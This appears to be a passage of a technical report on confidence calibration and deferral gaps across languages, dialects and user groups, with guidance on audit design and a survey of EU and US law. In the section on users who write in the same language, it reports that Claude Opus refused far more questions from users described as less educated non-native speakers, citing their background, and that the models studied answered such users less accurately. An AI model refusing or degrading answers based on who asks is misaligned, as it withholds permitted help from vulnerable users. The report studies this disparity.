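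To compare languages at equal difficulty, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten levels by their difficulty in English, compared the languages within each level and averaged the results. This removed the advantage that English confidence gains from separating easy questions from hard ones, but between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on how Grimbly measured difficulty and weighted the levels.

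The remaining AUROC gap may reflect harder questions rather than less informative confidence in African languages, since a question that is easy in English may be hard for the same model in Yoruba. Within the four easiest difficulty levels, accuracy was 46 to 56 percentage points lower in African languages, and the AUROC gap was largest where the accuracy gap was largest. Where the accuracies were close, both were near chance, and confidence ranked answers poorly in every language. Grimbly concludes that either could explain the remaining gap and that the data are insufficient to separate them. In both cases, confidence is less useful to people asking in African languages for judging which answers are correct.

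Machine-translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the gap at equal difficulty. Larger models did not close it. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in African languages. The gap in AUROC was wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The results cover only multiple-choice questions translated from English, so questions originally written in these languages might give different results.

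### Why the gap differs between models

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied eight model families in more than 100 languages. The next table shows token-probability results for four of these families on a benchmark in 15 languages.

| Model | ECE: English | ECE: other languages | AUROC: English | AUROC: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
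| Aya | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

By ECE, Qwen3 is almost equally well calibrated in English and the other languages, and Olmo3 is slightly better calibrated in the other languages. But AUROC was higher in English for all eight model families, so deferral would work less well in other languages even for models with similar ECEs across languages.

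The models also err in different directions, with Llama 3 underconfident outside English and Aya overconfident in every language. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues link this to training. Llama 3's developers focused on English when training it to act as an assistant, while Aya's prioritized covering many languages. Qwen3's training data covered 119 languages, up from 29 for its predecessor, and the ECE gap between English and other languages shrank from 0.05 to 0.02.

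A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally produces its probabilities at the last one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability of the model's final answer at each earlier layer. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, for example from the 24th of Llama 3's 32 layers, and then worsened. They suggest that the last layers adapt the model's output to English, which makes its confidence less reliable in other languages. Averaging the probabilities from the better-calibrated layers, chosen separately for each language, improved calibration for all the models. Unlike Platt scaling, this averaging produces a new score for each answer, so it could also change how answers rank by confidence.

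Most users see only what a model writes, not its token probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared ways of measuring confidence in 23 versions of open-weight models, across English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. On multiple-choice questions, token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement, verbal expressions such as "probably", and then stated percentages. English was better calibrated than every other language, although its difference from French was not statistically significant. The ranking of methods may not hold for open-ended answers, where verbal expressions did slightly better than token probability in a smaller test.

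The team also asked seven to ten native speakers of each language how confident an AI model seemed when it used particular expressions. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into expressions of low certainty than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into expressions of high certainty. A model could therefore be equally well calibrated in two languages and still mislead readers of one. The size of this effect is uncertain because a language model wrote different expressions for each language, and the wording may account for some of the differences.

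A model's final answer can also leave out uncertainty that appears in its written reasoning. In an example from *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), the reasoning includes several possible meanings of a Swahili question, but the answer presents one solution without mentioning the uncertainty.

### One threshold for every language

The models in these studies are open-weight and mostly small, so the results may not carry over to current frontier models. Grimbly's comparison of model sizes suggests the gap could grow, while the improvement from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 suggests broader training could shrink it. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that two models' accuracy varied only to a limited extent across 43 languages, but accuracy does not measure how reliable their confidence is.

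Yao and colleagues tested current commercial decision models from three companies, including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. These models return a probability for each option of a fixed question instead of writing text. They sent each model 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and asked which of 59 things the user wanted. The system handled a request automatically if the top probability was at least 0.9. For "hey siri what's the time", gpt-6-luna chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would get an automatic reply.

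| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| English lead among requests answered correctly in both languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| The same lead after translating requests into English | 0.8 points | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
| English lead in coverage if each language has its own threshold, set for a 5% error rate | 17.3 points | 18.0 points | 18.9 points |
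| The same lead after translating requests into English | 13.7 points | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |

The English leads are averages over the 50 other languages. For gpt-6-luna, the problem did not show up in the ECE, which differed from the English value by at most 1.8 percentage points in any language, while coverage was up to 32 points lower. A well-calibrated model can have such a coverage gap, because if it is right less often in Swahili, it should be less confident in Swahili. But lower accuracy does not explain the whole gap. When Yao and colleagues adjusted the figures as if 75% of answers were right in every language, English still led by 7 to 9 points.

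Translation errors in the test questions don't fully explain the gap either. The team also used 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, and English versions by human translators. Among requests answered correctly in both versions, the systems handled the English translation 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the original.

Separate thresholds did not make coverage equal, because keeping errors at 5% means deferring more often in languages where the model is less accurate or its confidence ranks answers less well. Translating requests first helped more, but this depends on a good translator. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that only Gemini 3 Flash remained clearly usable in a test with African and South American languages, scoring 75.4 compared with 43.7 for the next-best model.

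The three systems were rarely wrong on the requests they handled, with an error rate of at most 8.2% in any language. On a different task, judging how two sentences relate to each other, the same error rate rose to 29% in Urdu. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 of the highest-ranked open-weight decision models in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. With a threshold chosen to make 95% of accepted answers right in English, only 90% were right in Tamil, although the models also deferred more often. A system can therefore handle fewer requests from speakers of other languages and make more mistakes on those it does handle.

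Restoring 95% accuracy in Tamil would have reduced coverage there to 60%, compared with 85% in English. All eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the 17 built on other models lost 3 to 6. Du and colleagues also warn that tests can understate these gaps. On one benchmark, the models' accuracy was 91% in English, 87% on versions translated by a language model and 81% on human translations of the same questions.

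People whose questions are deferred more often may benefit if the system passes uncertain questions from a small model to a larger, more accurate one. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When questions in all four languages were ranked together by confidence, the share that went to the larger model differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Giving each language the same quota removed this difference with little loss of overall accuracy. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, though, low confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying the questions that the larger model would correct. The models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about larger systems.

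### Users who write in the same language

People who write in the same language can also get answers of different quality. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the user. They varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the user was described as less educated or as a non-native English speaker than when there was no description.

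Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from users described as less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the user was not described. It sometimes wrote that it could not give a confident answer because of the user's background, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. In those cases it deferred based on who was asking instead of how likely its answer was to be right. The models are now several generations old, and users rarely introduce themselves like this, but systems that remember earlier conversations may have similar information.

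*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that language models had answered correctly in standard American English and rewrote them in other dialects. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell to between 84% and 92% in African American English and between 81% and 91% in Indian English. Because accuracy on the original questions was 100% by selection, any rewording could only lower it, so dialect may not explain the whole drop.

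In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a language model to translate Chinese users' requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then gave the translations to 34 open-weight models. Spelling and grammar mistakes mostly did not carry over into the responses, but poor organisation and vocabulary did. Improving one aspect of a request's fluency by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Each effect is small, but a less fluent request may be weaker in several aspects at once. Another language model scored the responses, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ones.

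None of these three studies varied the user's age or disability. They measured accuracy, refusals or quality, not calibration, so they do not show whether deferral would protect the users who get worse answers. If a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, the system will defer more of these users' questions; otherwise, they will receive more wrong answers that look reliable.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, measured how well calibrated models were when identifying features of Indian English in short texts. The decision model Jev had an ECE of 0.063, less than half its typical value on similar tasks and the lowest of the 22 models tested, which included frontier models. This is encouraging, but the dialect was in the texts the models labelled, not in the instructions. Good calibration on one task also doesn't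 guarantee good calibration on another. When Jev had to recognise empathy in conversations, its answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right only 38% of the time.

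## How to audit a system that serves many kinds of users

An audit has to test a system on the decision it will support and the people it will affect. Before measuring anything, the auditor identifies the decision, checks that the recorded outcome is the right one, and then chooses the groups.

### The decision and the outcome

The same error in a predicted probability can leave a lender earning less than it expected from one group and have no effect in another. Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on each repaid loan, loses 4 units on each default, and lends only if the predicted risk is below 20%. If it accepts 100 applicants with a predicted risk of 10%, it expects to earn 90 − 40 = 50 units. If 14 of them default, it earns only 86 − 56 = 30. If the predicted risk is instead 50% and the true rate is 54%, the error is still 4 percentage points, but it makes no difference because the lender would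 refuse these applicants at either rate.

*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) proposes a measure that takes this into account. For each case, it compares the benefit the user expects from acting on the prediction with the benefit the user gets. It then finds the range of expected benefits in which these differences add up to the largest total. If this total is small, a user who acts whenever the expected benefit is high enough could gain little by first adjusting the expected benefits without changing their order.

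The result of an audit depends on whose benefit the auditor counts. Suppose the predicted default risk for one group is so high that the lender refuses all its members. The lender expects no profit from them and makes none, so an auditor who compares only the lender's expected and actual profit will find no error. An auditor who counts the value of a loan to applicants who would have repaid it will find a large error. Auditors should therefore state whose gains and losses they count.

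The auditor then has to find out how outcomes were recorded and which people's outcomes are missing. The auditor also has to check for label bias by measuring the outcome a second way for a sample of people in each group.

### Choosing the groups

The auditor should list some groups before looking at the results, including legally protected groups and those with the most to lose from an error. The list should also include intersections, such as older women from one ethnic group. Two sexes, five age bands and five ethnic groups produce 50 non-overlapping intersections.

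An audit can then search for problems nobody expected. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) generates groups at random. The method starts with the whole population, picks a characteristic such as age, splits the people at its median value and keeps one half. It repeats this with other characteristics until the group reaches a minimum size, and it keeps every group formed along the way. One run might produce people over 50, then people over 50 with low incomes, then the women among them.

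One suggested minimum group size is about 10 members. That is enough to run the method but not to draw conclusions about a group, because a rate near 0.5 estimated from 10 people has a margin of error of about 0.31.

Auditors need separate data for finding groups with poor calibration and for measuring the errors in those groups. Suppose a model gives perfectly calibrated predictions near 0.5 to 1,000 separate groups of 400 people. By chance alone, the observed rate in the worst-looking group will typically differ from the prediction by more than 0.08. If the auditor finds that group in one half of the data and measures it again in the other half, most of this apparent error will disappear, whereas a real error would remain.

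### What to measure in each group

No single measure covers all the failures described so far, so the auditor should report several for each group.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average residual | Predictions that are too high or too low for the group as a whole | Errors that cancel between high and low predictions |
| Calibration at each prediction level | Errors that cancel in the group's average | A score that gives everyone the group's average |
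| AUROC | A score that tells members of the group apart poorly | Predictions in the right order that are all too high |
| False positive and false negative rates at the threshold in use | Which mistakes the group's members face | Whether a gap comes from the threshold or from different base rates |
| Coverage, with the error rate on the cases the system handles | A system that defers one group's cases more often | What happens to the people whose cases it defers |

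The auditor should calculate error rates at the threshold the system actually uses, since its performance at other thresholds doesn't affect anyone. If the organisation plans to change the threshold, the auditor should report the rates at both the current and planned thresholds.

### How many cases an audit needs

The margin of error for a rate p estimated from n cases, with 95% confidence, is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near 0.5 and a margin of 0.05,

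n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385.

To check calibration at ten prediction levels in each of 50 separate groups, the auditor needs 385 cases in each of 500 bins, or 192,500 in total. The next table shows how this number changes with the aim of the audit.

| Aim for each of the 50 groups | Total cases |
|---|---|
| Average residual to within 0.05 | 19,250 |
| Outcome rate in each of ten bins to within 0.05 | 192,500 |
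| False negative rate to within 0.05, if 10% of people have the outcome | 192,500 |
| Outcome rate in each of ten bins to within 0.025 | 768,500 |

Estimating the false negative rate takes a large sample because only people with the outcome count toward it. The difference between two groups' rates is also less precise than either rate alone. If each rate has a margin of error of 0.05, the difference has a margin of about 0.07.

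These totals assume that every bin gets its share of cases. If one group makes up 0.5% of users, a random sample would need 770,000 people to include 3,850 from that group. Auditors can use a much smaller sample if they sample small groups more heavily and correct for this when calculating overall figures.

Rare outcomes need a smaller margin of error. At a rate of 0.05, a margin of 0.05 takes only 73 cases, but the true rate could then be anywhere from almost zero to twice the estimate. A margin of 0.01 takes about 1,825 cases.

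An auditor with too little data on one group can pool information across groups. Suppose, based on past audits, that groups' true average errors usually lie within about 0.05 of zero (a standard deviation of 0.05), and that predictions are near 0.5. The best estimate of a group's error is then its observed average residual times n/(n + 100), where n is the number of cases in the group. If the observed residual is 0.20, the pooled estimate is 0.04 for a group with 25 cases and 0.18 for a group with 900.

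Pooling prevents false alarms about small groups, but it can also hide a real problem in a group unlike the others. The auditor should therefore publish each group's original estimate and its margin of error next to the pooled one.

If an auditor tests a perfectly calibrated model on 50 separate groups at the usual 5% level, there is a 92% chance that at least one group will appear miscalibrated. The simplest fix, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 500 bins, each test uses a level of 0.01%, and keeping the margin of error at 0.05 takes about 1,514 cases per bin instead of 385.

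A less strict correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that the audit flags. This suits a first screening, when the auditor will recheck the flagged groups on new data. With either method, a group that passes may still have an error too small for the audit to detect, so the auditor should report how large an error the audit could have missed.

### A measure without bins

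The ECE is a poor way to compare groups of different sizes. It ignores the sign of each bin's gap, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for two groups, its predictions for each are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the auditor uses ten bins. The ECE will average about 0.10 for a group of 100 people and 0.01 for a group of 10,000, so the smaller group's predictions will appear much worse calibrated.

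Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that even with more data, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model stays above zero if the auditor narrows the bins so much that the number of cases per bin doesn't grow. They also warn that an analyst can change the result, deliberately or not, by choosing different bins, which is a particular problem when a regulator wants one standard for everyone.

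They recommend the estimated cumulative calibration error, or ECCE, which needs no bins. The auditor sorts the cases by prediction, adds up the residuals over every possible run of neighbouring cases, and takes the largest total, ignoring its sign:

ECCE = (1/n) × max |Σ (yₖ − fₖ)|,

where yₖ is the outcome of case k, fₖ is its prediction, and the sum covers one run. An ECCE of 0.05 could mean that predictions are 0.05 too low for everybody, or 0.25 too low for a fifth of the people.

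To judge whether chance could explain the result, the auditor divides it by

σ = (1/n) × √(Σ fₖ(1 − fₖ)),

where this sum covers all the cases. In a large sample, the ratio ECCE/σ averages about 1.6 for a calibrated model and exceeds 2.5 only about 5% of the time.

As Tax and colleagues explain, the ECCE measures how large the error is, and the ratio measures how strong the evidence for it is. In their example, two models both have an ECCE of 0.05, but the ratio is 20 for one and 2 for the other. With predictions near 0.5, this would happen if the first model were audited on 40,000 cases and the second on 400. The first model is clearly miscalibrated, but the second model's error could be due to chance.

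For the clinic in the first table, the residuals in the five bins total +12, +5, 0, −9 and −8. If we treat everyone in a bin as having the bin's average prediction, the largest total over consecutive bins is 17, so the ECCE is 17/1,000 = 0.017. Since σ is 0.013, the ratio of the ECCE to σ is only 1.3. Yet a standard chi-squared test, which compares each bin's total with the variation expected in that bin, gives a p-value of about 0.01. This test gives more weight to errors in predictions near 0 and 1, where outcomes should vary least. The ECCE is a good default, but it can miss errors that other tests detect.

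To cover many groups, Guy and colleagues calculate the ratio for each group and report the largest. They multiply it by the σ of the whole population to return it to the original scale:

M = σ₀ × max (ECCE_g/σ_g).

In their experiments, leaving out the division by σ_g produced a much noisier measure. But the division also gives small groups less weight. With predictions near 0.5, an ECCE of 0.20 in a group of 100 and one of 0.04 in a group of 2,500 are both 4 times σ_g, so they count equally in M even though the smaller group's error is five times as large. An audit should therefore report the size of the error in each group as well as M.

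### Group differences that came from the estimator

A flaw in the software that calculates the ECE can make calibration appear to differ between groups. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) evaluates a detector that estimates the probability that a video frame shows a manipulated face. Biswas reported that the detector was less well calibrated for some groups of people, and later found such a flaw.

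The software sorted the frames by score and divided them into bins of equal size. Recalibration with isotonic regression had given many frames the same score, and the software left tied frames in the order of the original file. That file listed real and fake frames separately, so many bins contained only one kind.

In one case, every frame had a score of 0.838, and 83.0% of the frames were fake. The true calibration error was therefore 0.008. But the bins with only real frames had an apparent error of 0.838, and those with only fake frames had one of 0.162. Their weighted average is

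0.170 × 0.838 + 0.830 × 0.162 = 0.277.

The software reported 0.268, slightly less because one bin contained both kinds.

Biswas corrected the flaw by putting tied frames in random order. The calibration error in each group fell by a factor of two to four, and the seemingly significant differences by gender, age and skin appearance disappeared. The table shows how much higher the error was in the worst group than over all frames.

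| Characteristic | Corrected difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.012 | −0.006 to 0.019 |
| Age | 0.045 | −0.018 to 0.062 |
| Ethnicity | 0.030 | −0.096 to 0.053 |
| Skin appearance (shiny or not) | 0.011 | −0.015 to 0.018 |

These results do not show that the detector is equally well calibrated for everyone. The frames came from only 70 people, and frames of the same person tend to produce similar errors, so Biswas calculated the intervals by resampling people instead of frames. The intervals are wide enough that the error for the worst age group could be about 0.06 higher than the overall error. The same caution applies to any audit with repeated records, such as several hospital visits by one patient.

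An auditor can test for this flaw in a few minutes by giving the software a file sorted by outcome in which every case has the same prediction. The reported error should equal the difference between that prediction and the outcome rate. AUROC comparisons don't use bins, so this flaw doesn't affect them.

### Why the distance to multicalibration is hard to measure

An auditor could also try to summarise the results in one number by measuring how much the predictions would have to change to become calibrated in every group. But Derhake, Devic and colleagues show in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (2026) that no finite sample is enough to measure this distance reliably.

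An earlier example shows why. Two overlapping groups, A and B, divided a population into four equal cells. The outcome rate was 0.2 among people in both groups or neither, and 0.6 among people in exactly one. Predicting 0.4 for everyone was perfectly calibrated within A, within B and among the people outside each, so the distance from multicalibration was zero.

Now suppose the rate among people who are only in A is 0.6001. The rate in A is then slightly above 0.4, while the rate in B is still exactly 0.4, so one prediction can no longer match both. The only perfectly multicalibrated model is now the one that predicts each cell's true rate, and those rates differ from 0.4 by about 0.2 on average. A change of 0.0001 in one cell has raised the distance from 0 to about 0.2. For a sample of any size, some change too small to detect would have the same effect.

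A common alternative is to measure each group's distance from calibration, weight it by the group's size, and report the largest weighted distance. An auditor can estimate this number from samples, but it can be tiny even when the nearest multicalibrated model is far away. In the example, it is close to zero even if the rate is 0.6001.

Derhake and colleagues propose two replacements and prove that they are equivalent. One smooths out the sudden jumps in the distance, and the other requires calibration in every intersection of the groups. In the example, the prediction of 0.4 is about 0.2 away from meeting this stricter condition whether the rate is 0.6 or 0.6001, so the jump disappears.

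This is a strong reason to include intersections in an audit. However, the result guarantees only that some finite sample is enough, and the number of intersections can grow quickly. Most auditors who study many groups will still have to report approximate errors for the intersections that contain enough people.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

Many organisations do not record their users' race or ethnicity, so auditors often infer it. The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group, based on how common their surname is in that group and the racial makeup of their neighbourhood.

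Mistakes in these estimates usually make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose a model's predictions are 0.10 too low for Black users and correct on average for white users. Suppose also that 70% of the people labelled Black and 10% of those labelled white are really Black, and that mislabelled people are typical of their true group. The measured error will be 0.07 for people labelled Black and 0.01 for people labelled white, so the gap will appear to be 0.06 instead of 0.10.

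Auditors can also use the probabilities of group membership directly. Somebody with a 70% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member when the auditor adds up that group's errors. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) studies calibration measured this way. Its approach accounts for uncertainty about membership, but it assumes that membership is unrelated to the outcome once the other information about a person is known. This will often be false if that information is only a name and an address.

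Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured how much this matters using 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They compared language models with older tools and used each one's results to estimate known facts about the voters. BIRDiE, in the last row of the table, is a statistical method that estimates each person's race from both the BISG probabilities and the outcome.

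| Method | Black share of the sample | How much more often Black voters than white voters were registered Democrats | How much older white voters were than Black voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 25.0% | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| BISG, most likely group | 22.7% | 28.9 points | 1.6 years |
| BISG, weighted by probability | 22.5% | 22.2 points | 1.0 year |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7% | 33.8 points | 10.3 years |
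| BIRDiE with BISG | 22.8% | 54.9 points | 3.8 years |

Weighting by probability did worse on both differences than assigning each person to the most likely group. BIRDiE came close to the true values, but it assumes that the outcome is unrelated to the name among people of the same race in the same area. In a calibration audit, the residual would replace party registration as the outcome, and nobody has shown that this assumption holds for residuals.

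The language model's results show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly classified 89% of the voters it labelled, compared with 79% for pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter records. But Haiku labelled only half of the voters in the four main categories, and pyethnicity correctly classified 94% of the half it was most confident about. Haiku left 75% of Black voters unlabelled. Those it marked "Unknown" were older than Black voters in general, so the Black voters it labelled were unusually young, which explains most of the error in the age gap.

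Adding pyethnicity's labels for the missing voters reduced the error in the age gap from 6.0 years to 0.1, but the combined labels still understated the gap in party registration by about half. None of the tools could identify the 2,000 voters in the sample who had chosen another category, such as American Indian or multiracial. An audit based on inferred race will therefore miss any poor predictions for these groups.

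It is better to ask a sample of users about their own characteristics than to infer them. The request should clearly explain how the auditor will use the answers. People who answer may differ from those who don't, but the auditor can partly check this by comparing the system's scores for both. The auditor can also use the sample to estimate how often inferred labels are wrong in each group.

### What the law requires

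European law now makes it easier to collect the data for such an audit but does not always require one. On 24 July 2026, the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment to its AI Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Providers and deployers of any AI system may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do so.

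The processing must be strictly necessary, and organisations must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would be enough. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment does not require anyone to look for bias.

The Act's original text requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and, where appropriate, to describe a system's performance for the specific groups it is meant to serve. But the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A description of performance could reveal most of the failures in this report if it included calibration and ranking for each group, but a provider could choose to report only accuracy.

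Colorado has moved away from requiring organisations to prevent discrimination in advance. Its 2024 AI law would have required users of AI systems to take various steps against algorithmic discrimination (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

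Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers to tell the organisations that use their systems about intended uses, training data and known limitations. Those organisations must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as a loan or a job. Anyone the decision goes against can ask for corrections to inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, for a human review.

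None of these duties requires separate tests for each group. Developers only have to disclose limitations they know about, so a developer who never tests a system on older users has nothing to disclose about them. Human review is also unlikely to reveal miscalibration, because a reviewer sees only one case at a time. People have a right to correct their data, but not their scores.

The threat of lawsuits may encourage more testing. Developers and deployers can be liable for discrimination, and a company cannot use a contract to make somebody else pay for its own discriminatory acts (Holland & Knight, 2026). It is unclear how strictly the state will enforce the rest of the law. In October 2026, the attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making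 Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a US Chamber of Commerce submission asking for more time.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They cover fewer systems because they apply only to those that substantially replace human judgement, but they give people a right to opt out or to appeal to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for some systems that only assess how well an applicant would perform at a job or in a course. The exception applies only if the system works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully, so a business that wants to use the exception has a reason to test both.

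New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to get a yearly independent audit and publish a summary of it. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. A group's impact ratio is the share of its members that the tool selects, divided by the share selected from the group with the highest selection rate.

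Although the law does not cover loans, the same ratio can be calculated for the redlining bank. When the bank used only neighbourhoods, it accepted 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.25. This would have exposed a problem that calibration within groups had missed. When the bank used credit histories and held everyone to the same standard, the ratio was 0.56/0.74 = 0.76, still below the 0.8 that US agencies have traditionally used as a warning sign. A ratio below 0.8 therefore does not prove that a bank held groups to different standards.

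The impact ratio does not use outcomes, so it cannot show whether predictions are correct. A tool that picked half of each group at random would have a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio also would not have shown that the PREVENT equations predicted only about half of the observed risk for young Black adults.

Federal pressure to measure such differences weakened in April 2025, when an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to claims of disparate impact. US law has long allowed these claims, which allege that a practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. Workers can still bring such claims themselves because the order did not repeal the underlying statutes.

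### What developers publish and what outsiders can test

Developers of language models publish test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 listed the model's accuracy on a knowledge test translated into more than a dozen languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. That card and Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 also reported results on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about groups such as older people or immigrants.

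These tests are useful, but they don't show whether the model's confidence helps users recognise its mistakes. A developer would have to add the AUROC of the model's confidence in each language, and the coverage and error rate at a fixed threshold, to show that. BBQ tests answers about different groups of people, so it doesn't show how well the model serves users from those groups.

The checks outsiders can run depend on their access. They need to know who belongs to which group to find errors that cancel out across groups. To search for groups that nobody has listed, they also need the other information about each case. If they can query the system, they can send it the same request in two languages or dialects and compare the results.

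Auditors can learn a lot from such queries without access to a model's internal workings. The tests of commercial decision models in 51 languages needed only the models' returned probabilities and a set of requests with known answers. An outsider who can't see a language model's token probabilities has to rely on stated confidence or agreement, methods that worked even less well in African languages.
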